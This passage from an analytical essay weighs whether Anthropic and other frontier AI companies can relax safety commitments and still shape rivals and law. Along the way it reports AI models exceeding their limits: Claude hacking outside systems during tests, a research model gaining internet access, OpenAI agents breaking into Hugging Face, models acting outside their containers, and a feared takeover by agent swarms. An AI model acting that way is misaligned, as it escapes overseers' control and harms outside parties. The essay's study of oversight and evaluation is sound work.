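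OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the night of the deadline, so the Pentagon had a replacement almost at once. According to press reports, Altman said the agreement contained similar limits on domestic surveillance and on the use of force without human responsibility. But OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had refused. Within days it renegotiated the wording on surveillance, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

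The $200 million contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. Earlier in February, the company had announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the full contract would have added about 1.4% even if all the money had arrived in a single year. The label could have cost far more by driving away other customers. Anthropic's executives told a court in March that the government's measures might reduce its 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars, though they had reason to estimate high because they were asking the court for help.

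Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that February and at more than twice as much two months later. When it went public in November, it raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Some of the publicity helped, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the weekend after the refusal. Anthropic also kept its access to the rest of the government. Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, it and five other companies signed the White House accord.

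Anthropic's case shows that a frontier company can defy its own government and stay at the frontier, at least if the government carries out only part of its threat. The case is less informative about promises to pause, because Anthropic could refuse a customer's terms without delaying its next model.

### Four months with Mythos

Anthropic gave up time as well as money when it held back its Mythos models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It had the models in February 2026 but gave access only to selected cyber defence partners until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards and made the models generally available. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

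Nobody outside the company has measured that lead, but a Chinese model allows a rough check. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. If its developer needed about eight months to come close, Anthropic went half of that time without selling Mythos widely. American rivals are usually closer behind than Chinese ones, so Anthropic probably gave up a larger share of its lead over them.

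A company that delays a release can still use the model in its own research. Anthropic gave up revenue and customers for four months, but it could keep working on the next model. It had kept or regained the top place by November 2026, five months after the delay ended, when the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked its newly released Claude Fable 5.2 first among all models.

Anthropic also had ordinary business reasons to wait. If criminals had used Mythos to break into banks in March, the company would have faced lawsuits, angry customers and probably emergency regulation. A prudent company that didn't care about catastrophic risk might also have held the model back, although perhaps not for four months.

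Anthropic's biology safeguards have lasted longer. The company has applied its ASL-3 protections since May 2025, and Amodei says biologists joke about how strict they are. He says they are justified because trials of whether models help people make biological weapons gave concerning results, and because Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts. The most exact figures on the safeguards' effects come from early 2025, when Anthropic reported that a version of the filters made a model about 24% more expensive to run and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. The added expense is considerable, and biologists may switch to competitors. But most customers never ask about pathogens, so a company can keep such safeguards for years without losing its main markets.

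### Pauses after things went wrong

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were shorter. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in and the finding about Astra, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It kept selling its existing models throughout.

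OpenAI has not published an estimate of what it lost by pausing. In November, within two months of the second pause, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and remained one of the leading companies, though Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's newest model first. OpenAI might have been first if it had not paused, but a gap between two models can have many causes, and eleven days is a small part of the time it takes to develop a model.

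That summer, Anthropic "paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models" after discovering that Claude had hacked into outside systems during tests, Gizmodo reported. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Mills and Sabin added that product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Because the two companies slowed down at around the same time, neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have if it had slowed down alone.

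A company whose model escapes its test environment has strong selfish reasons to stop training. The model might damage the company's own systems or attack someone who will sue. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a danger that threatened the public more than itself. They show that a company can interrupt its most valuable training for days or weeks and then resume, which matters for proposals for conditional pauses.

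Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses as a first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", instead of companies deciding case by case to slow down. A rival can't plan around a pause it learns about afterwards, and outsiders can't easily check how much of the work stopped.

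### The scope of the November pause

On 30 November Amodei announced several restraints at once, and press reports sometimes conflated them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei applied the six weeks only to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He gave no end date for the pause in releases.

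| What Anthropic is holding back | For how long | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, are good enough | Sales of models already released |
| Pretraining of the next generation | At least six weeks, from November to January | Research, and further training of existing models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Length not announced | Limited use while Anthropic tests the model and strengthens its monitoring |
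| Use of a new frontier-advancing model in research to improve later models | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Other uses of the model |

The pause in releases delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. These transfers may turn out to be the company's biggest sacrifice, since such researchers are very hard to replace and the first group moved indefinitely.

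Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to pretraining. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much smaller figure. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so the company can start the later run with better methods and make up most of the lost time. The two estimates measure different things, because a company can lose customers through a late launch even if its research is barely behind. But a smaller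 research delay puts Anthropic's place at the frontier at less risk, which makes its pause a weaker test of premise 1.

Lifland thinks the 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid automated progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, but he chose a wait about a fifth as long for Anthropic alone. The difference roughly indicates how much he thinks competition limits Anthropic.

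Readers on LessWrong were unsure how much Anthropic had stopped. One asked whether it had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, someone inside the company would probably reveal it. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish how it used its computers in those weeks.

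Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported, so investors evidently didn't expect the pause to ruin the company. But the share price is a poor measure of the pause's cost, because there were also rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The competitive effect will be visible only after January, when pretraining is due to start and rivals will have had time to catch up or join the pause.

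### Nine charges and nine sacrifices

Six weeks earlier, Amodei had argued that Anthropic's overall record proved it was willing to accept such costs. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's answer to criticism of its leaked draft bill did not address the main issue. Mowshowitz listed his nine criticisms and included Amodei's reply of 21 October, in which Amodei sorted them into three groups.

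| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own team designing chips | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slowdown |
| It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends enormous amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research | The same |
| It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop | Necessary for flexibility |
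| It was the first to add a weaker compliance framework, which has no binding rules for internal use of models | Necessary for flexibility |
| It told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, then retreated from the letter | Anthropic could have handled this better |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled this better |
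| It shared a draft bill that would override state laws and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system | Anthropic could have handled this better |

Amodei conceded the last three only in part. By Mowshowitz's reading, he did not think it clearly wrong to make some mistakes of this kind, because a company that never made any would be too cautious. The letter about the hacking incidents was one of several disputes with Congress on the subject. Rep. Casar's office published a letter calling Anthropic's response to earlier questions "insufficient", in particular because the company had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

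Amodei answered with nine decisions from the past year that he said were good for safety and very costly to the business. They included the dispute with the Pentagon, the delay to Mythos, the biology safeguards, the refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and support for export controls on chips. He also listed Anthropic's part in California's SB 53 and other state laws, its detailed reports on models and risks, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's list.

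The two lists are hard to compare because Calvin mostly described what speeds up the race, while Amodei described what Anthropic had given up. A gift of 5% of the stock is extremely expensive, but it doesn't slow the development of any model. Some of the choices also help Anthropic compete. Export controls limit the chips available to its Chinese rivals, and by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, Anthropic avoids helping them catch up. Both policies may still be right, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic accepts a competitive disadvantage for safety.

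Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial and did not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". He thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic's strategy of racing to superintelligence while setting a good example, because he thinks it encourages others to do both and considers the example still "woefully inadequate". In his view, Anthropic could be the best of the leading companies and still do less than the danger requires.

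That judgement depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks very good if careful engineering and sincere concern for safety are enough, and much worse if they aren't. The exchange over the two lists can't resolve that question, because even a complete account of Anthropic's sacrifices would not show whether its methods will work on more capable models.

### Delays shorter than the lead

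All the delays were short compared with the gaps between companies. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months when it had a lead of several months, and it has delayed pretraining by six weeks when the leading companies are a few months apart. OpenAI's pauses lasted less than a month in total. The halt that Karnofsky feared under the old policy might have lasted years. The cases are evidence against the claim that a company will fall behind if it gives up a few weeks or a large contract, but they don't show what would happen if it stopped for longer than its lead.

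The companies also chose these lines themselves. Anthropic was free to abandon its promise to pause, which it thought would hurt it too much, and to keep its military limits, whose consequences it thought it could manage. If companies usually drop the promises that would ruin them, the ones they keep will nearly always look manageable. A fairer test would be a promise that a company could not escape, such as one written into law, but no frontier company has yet had to keep such a promise at great harm to itself.

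A company's ability to keep a costly line also depends on its strength. In 2026 Anthropic had a leading model, fast-growing revenue and investors eager for its shares. A company in fourth place with six months of cash might not survive the loss of a large customer. The closest example of a weaker company is Anthropic in 2022, when it had almost no revenue and did not release the first Claude. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took most of the market, and Anthropic released Claude only the following March. Anthropic still reached the frontier, but training a competitive model was far cheaper then, so a small company would probably find it harder to recover today.

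The dates for the first half of 2026 don't fit well with one possible defense of the frontier argument, which is that Anthropic was strong enough for its later restraint only because it had relaxed its commitments earlier. Anthropic already had its large revenue when it dropped its promise to pause on 24 February, and it had its first Mythos models that same month, so it had built that strength under the stricter policy. The smaller changes of 2024 and 2025 may have helped, for instance by making the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet, but Anthropic has never said that it would have had to delay a model without these changes.

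The reply is more convincing for the autumn. In the weeks before the November pause, as Constantin reported, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The old policy required security against state-backed attackers for any model that crossed a similar threshold. If Karnofsky was right that Anthropic couldn't have built such security in time, the company would have had to stop or use its exit clause, and it might not have been first in November. This is the best support for premise 1 from 2026, but it depends on Anthropic's own account of what it could have built.

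One of Amodei's main reasons for delaying pretraining was the need to guard the next model's weights better. Anthropic's old promise would have required it to improve that security before going so far. Anthropic kept a lead by dropping the promise, and it is now using six weeks of that lead to do security work it would otherwise have had to do earlier.

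## Evidence that frontier companies changed what others do

Anthropic's lead can justify relaxing a promise only if the company can use that lead to change what rivals and governments do (premise 2) and those changes make AI safer (premise 3). Outsiders can check these two premises of the frontier argument better than the others, because a change in a rival's policy or in a law usually leaves a dated written record.

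When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it also assessed what the old one had achieved. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, that some companies had built filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons, and that the principles behind such policies had helped to inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it reported that this had mostly not happened.

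The admission makes the rest easier to believe. But in each success, others acted after Anthropic did, which counts as influencing safety only if they would not have acted anyway.

### Who spread the safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, but the idea was not Anthropic's alone. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general design, in which a developer states what capabilities it can handle with its current protections and when it would have to stop until those protections improve. METR, then called ARC Evals, does not build frontier models. The forum version, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, mentions that METR had been consulting several parties on such policies, so METR was probably promoting them before Anthropic published its own.

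The British government also asked leading companies for their safety policies, in September 2023, ahead of its summit at Bletchley Park. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first among the areas it asked about. The companies published their answers on 27 October, a day after OpenAI announced that it was writing what became the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had seen Anthropic's example and received the government's request within weeks of each other, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary written soon afterwards, credits the summit's organisers with getting policies from all the biggest laboratories, "even Meta".

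Google DeepMind took eight months to publish its framework, which is longer than "a few months" suggests. It did so on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit at which Google and fifteen other companies promised to write one. The summit explains that date better than Anthropic's example does. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post, welcomed the promise but said people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies contained or whether companies followed them. If that is right, a rival can get much of the credit for a framework without taking on the same duties, and counting frameworks overstates how much safety improved.

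Anthropic's example probably still helped. Officials can more easily ask for a policy that a company has already written, and the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* noted that several firms were already implementing capability scaling. Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI might have published something later or vaguer. But Anthropic wasn't in the lead at the time, as its Claude 2 was behind OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model in September 2023. The policy Anthropic offered as an example was also the strict one, which still included the implied promise to pause.

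### Filters against biological weapons

The dates fit Anthropic's second claim less well. In January 2025 Anthropic published research on classifiers that check both what users ask and what the model answers, and in May it deployed them with its ASL-3 safeguards. By then OpenAI had been running its own filter for a month. When it released o3 and o4-mini in April, it described a monitor that looked for requests about biological and chemical threats and had the model refuse them. In July it used a stronger version for ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as having High biological capability. In August xAI reported filters for biological and chemical weapons on Grok 4, and Google DeepMind said it had added protections to a model that had reached its early-warning level for such weapons.

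OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's January research. It also had its own reasons to act. Its framework had covered biological weapons since 2023, and it had offered developers a general filter for harmful text since 2022. The two companies' models were improving at biology at about the same rate, so their safety teams would have faced the same problem at about the same time, whoever published first.

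The better evidence of influence comes from xAI, which had done the least. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and in August xAI published the report that described the filters. The researchers spoke for themselves, but people listened partly because of where they worked.

Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. Anything rivals copied from them was therefore something Anthropic had to build to meet a commitment.

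### Three state laws

Lawmaking leaves better records, because companies write letters and legislators publish each version of a bill. Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take care to prevent catastrophes. Campaign groups, including an arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored the bill.

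In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand, and it opposed creating a new agency. In August legislators dropped the proposed agency, limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred and softened the standard of care. Wiener acknowledged that Anthropic had proposed several of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

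This is the clearest case of a frontier company changing a legal text, and the change weakened it. The original bill may have had no chance of passing, and Anthropic's conditional support may have brought it closer to becoming law. But the companies that wanted no bill at all were also at the frontier.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on it. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, days before the final vote and shortly after legislators removed a requirement for independent audits. Newsom signed the bill later that month. The final law lets the state accept designated federal rules in place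 of its own for incident reporting, which partly meets OpenAI's request.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any significant change. These requirements closely resemble the form of Anthropic's RSP, which supports the company's claim to have informed the law. But the law sets few requirements for the framework's content, so a company may still weaken its own as long as it gives reasons.

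Anthropic had a smaller part in New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 the legislature passed a stronger version without the backing of Anthropic or OpenAI. That version forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, criticised it as too broad and worried about large fines for technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature to remove the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and bring the text closer to California's. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result.

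### When companies use their voice against rules

OpenAI and Google have used their position to argue for fewer rules as well. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep general-purpose systems like GPT-3 out of the high-risk category of its AI Act. In March 2025 both companies asked the US government to override state laws on frontier AI. But that June, Anthropic's Amodei argued publicly against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate struck the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. State officials from both parties had opposed it too, so Anthropic's objection can't have been decisive.

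The AI industry also funds both sides of the debate over regulation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of more than $100 million that favours light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A company that had fallen far behind probably couldn't have afforded that, which supports premise 2. But $20 million is a fraction of what the industry spends to promote light regulation.

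Then, on 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws Anthropic had counted among its policy's successes eight months earlier.

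Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer called the draft weaker because it would let evaluators certify themselves and make blocking a model much harder. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

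*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints, with objections, a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, that only a few offices had received it, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He said the company favours overriding state law only in return for a strong federal standard. He also argued that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. Anthropic had recent reason to think so, since a court had just found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against it. Mowshowitz replied that the danger may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also objected that the government's only information from inside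 a company might come from an evaluator the company had picked.

The draft is decent evidence for premise 2, because congressional offices wanted Anthropic's wording, but poor evidence for premise 3. Even on the charitable reading that Anthropic was offering something that could pass, Anthropic's opening terms were weaker than those of a bill already before Congress. By 20 October, critics who have no frontier models had got Anthropic to promise to rewrite the part on state laws and make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

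### The thresholds persuaded few people

In 2023 Anthropic argued that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce convincing evidence of the danger. This was one of its oldest reasons for being at the frontier. By 2026 it had the models, but it admitted that its tests were often inconclusive, partly because its studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

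Outside reviewers with deep access have had the same trouble. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company and a friendly, well-informed reviewer can read the same evidence differently, a senator or a competitor has no strong reason to act on it.

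An accident did change minds. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down: AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The evidence came from frontier models, as Anthropic had predicted in 2023, but it came from a failure at OpenAI. Anthropic's careful measurements had not had the same effect.

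### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

The most promising case of one company following another began when Amodei promised in that essay to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to Anthropic, and the timing makes it almost certain that Anthropic's pledge affected when and how OpenAI made its own.

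The idea had already appeared in earlier work by METR and others, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites. That work argued that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model can do harm while a company is still training it or using it internally. Some companies had also begun giving outside evaluators access before September. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Meta took part even though it was not founded over worries about catastrophe.

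OpenAI was also under pressure from its own accident. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, ten days after Altman's pledge, the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Given that pressure, OpenAI might have invited evaluators in even if Anthropic had said nothing, though it would have had less reason to promise them the same access as an employee.

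On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main steps: internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president's leadership.

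Anthropic can claim some credit for this, since it had made outside evaluation a public issue that month. But Trump's circle regarded the company as an enemy, so it is unlikely to have dictated the accord's terms, and those terms fall well short of what Amodei had promised. The day before the signing, PBS News published an Associated Press report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), in which experts suspected both companies of trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The accord does not dispel that suspicion, because it relies on companies to police themselves.

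The companies' actions since then are easier to judge. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access, and that it was also using the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and desks.

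Three weeks later the team published its findings on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is sensible, but it complicates the frontier argument, because the closer a company is to the front, the more its evidence would help rivals and the less of it the company can show to the people it wants to persuade. Even so, the report raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds better AI, and some in the field called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be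 enough* (2026).

OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four partners. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their overseers, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".

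Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company dismissed him, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention what Altman had promised.

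Anthropic's example influenced its rival OpenAI, which now lets in outsiders who can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI was quick to say it would follow the example, but it has done so only partly. Companies had responded to the safety frameworks in the same way.

### Whether job candidates carry good practices

Amodei claims that rivals adopt a responsible practice once recruits cite it. If true, this would be the strongest link between Anthropic's success and other companies' behaviour. Some evidence beyond his own supports the part about recruits. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, which gives OpenAI good reason to find out why.

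There is little evidence that competition for safety researchers leads other companies to improve their practices. After Jan Leike left for Anthropic in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved his team but set up a board committee on safety within weeks. Public criticism from several departing staff explains the committee at least as well as competition for recruits does. Safety researchers who move to Anthropic also stop pressing for better practices inside the company they left.

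Staff who stay can also apply pressure. Before Amodei's September essay, employees of several companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* names Amodei, other senior people at Anthropic, and OpenAI's head of safety among the signatories. The letter is stronger evidence of influence by employees than by job candidates.

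### Influence without a frontier model

People who don't build frontier models have also had considerable influence on AI safety practices and law. METR helped design the companies' safety frameworks and was among the first to argue for the access that embedded evaluators now have. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported fixing weaknesses that British and American government testers had found in their safeguards. Academics wrote the report that informed California's SB 53, and advocacy groups sponsored the earlier bill, SB 1047.

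Former employees have quickly changed what companies do. In May 2024 OpenAI released former staff from agreements not to criticise the company, within days of a news report about the agreements. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, at the risk of losing most of his family's wealth. Anthropic released some former employees from similar terms that summer, after people outside the company raised questions.

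Governments can simply ask companies for early access to their models. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US government review its models before release under a voluntary executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Later that month it gave officials a preview of new models after the White House raised concerns (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*).

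The best argument for the companies is that outside evaluators need a company to give them access. METR could not have studied Anthropic's research without Anthropic's consent, and for years companies' reluctance to share limited such work more than evaluators' lack of skill did. But this shows only that some frontier company has to cooperate, and four did in early 2026. Premise 2 requires that the others would have refused without Anthropic.

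### What depended on the frontier, and what on a relaxation

The table gives a judgement on each change. "Helpful" means the change would probably have come anyway, but later or in a weaker form.

| Change | Was a place at the frontier needed? | Did it depend on a relaxation? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks, 2023–24 | Helpful, though first place was not | No. Anthropic's example was the strict policy |
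| OpenAI drops its non-criticism agreements, 2024 | Irrelevant | No |
| California amends SB 1047, 2024 | Helpful, to supporters and opponents alike | No |
| Rivals filter biological requests, 2025 | Helpful, probably a little | No. A commitment led Anthropic to build its filters |
| California passes SB 53, 2025 | Helpful | No sign of it |
| New York passes the RAISE Act, 2025 | Irrelevant to the first vote, perhaps helpful in narrowing the text | No sign of it |
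| OpenAI agrees to government reviews, June 2026 | Irrelevant for those asking | No |
| OpenAI promises embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Necessary for Anthropic to make a comparable offer | Possibly |
| Six companies sign the White House accord, September 2026 | Helpful, though Nvidia signed as a chipmaker | Possibly |

Most of the influence that Anthropic can plausibly claim came before February 2026, while its promise to pause was still in place. Only the last two changes could have resulted from dropping that promise. The smaller relaxations of 2024 and 2025 may have spared Anthropic some delay, but neither its allies nor its rivals seem to have responded to them.

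The relaxation deserves the credit only if Anthropic could not have set the example without it, which is doubtful. Anthropic needed advanced models that outsiders wanted to inspect, and it had its first Mythos models by February. It could have stopped training and still invited METR in. Altman might have given the offer less weight if Anthropic had seemed to be dropping out of the race, or more weight if the offer had come with a pause.

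## Evidence of what relaxing commitments cost

Relaxing a commitment is worthwhile only if the influence it preserves outweighs the harm it does (premise 4). Besides weakening a company's own safeguards, it could push rivals to move faster, encourage them to relax their own commitments, drive away careful staff, and teach outsiders to ignore AI companies' promises. There is some evidence for each of these harms, but much of it concerns competing at the frontier at all, which a company can do without relaxing its commitments.

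### Whether careful companies speed up the race

The clearest case of a careful company hurrying a rival began in the spring of 2022, when Anthropic trained the first Claude but did not release it. According to The Atlantic, rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI that autumn, and in November OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one of their own within weeks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of that month. Google's managers then declared a "code red", the New York Times reported, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

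People worried about AI risk founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, so OpenAI's reaction to Anthropic's model is good evidence that such companies can speed up a race. It provides little evidence about the effects of relaxing commitments, because Anthropic was showing restraint at the time and OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic having a good model at all. Such reactions make being at the frontier less valuable for safety, but Anthropic could not have prevented this one by keeping a promise about safeguards.

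Companies with no such origins have the same effect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025 he declared a code red in response to Google's Gemini 3, according to press reports. By then the race would probably have been nearly as fast without Anthropic. That is harder to say of 2022, when Google had a capable chatbot but was reluctant to release it until ChatGPT became popular.

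In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and no rival is known to have sped up as a result. Perhaps few had expected it to pause, in which case neither the promise nor its removal had much effect on the speed of the race. OpenAI certainly kept moving. It told reporters that on 28 August, ten days after announcing a pause in some of its training, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

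Relaxing its commitments may also let Anthropic itself move faster. If Lifland is right that a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, sparing a company that delay would bring them forward by about the same amount. But the old policy might have required Anthropic to halt for years. It would probably have started to hold Anthropic back only when its models crossed a high threshold for automating research, which the company says happened in the autumn of 2026. Most of any acceleration would come after that, so it is too early to measure.

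### How looser policies spread

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause that let it lower its safeguards if a rival lacked them. Google made some of its safeguards depend on other companies in February 2025, and OpenAI added a clause about rivals that April. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, written after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, describes the general pattern as "a race to the bottom on frontier AI safety".

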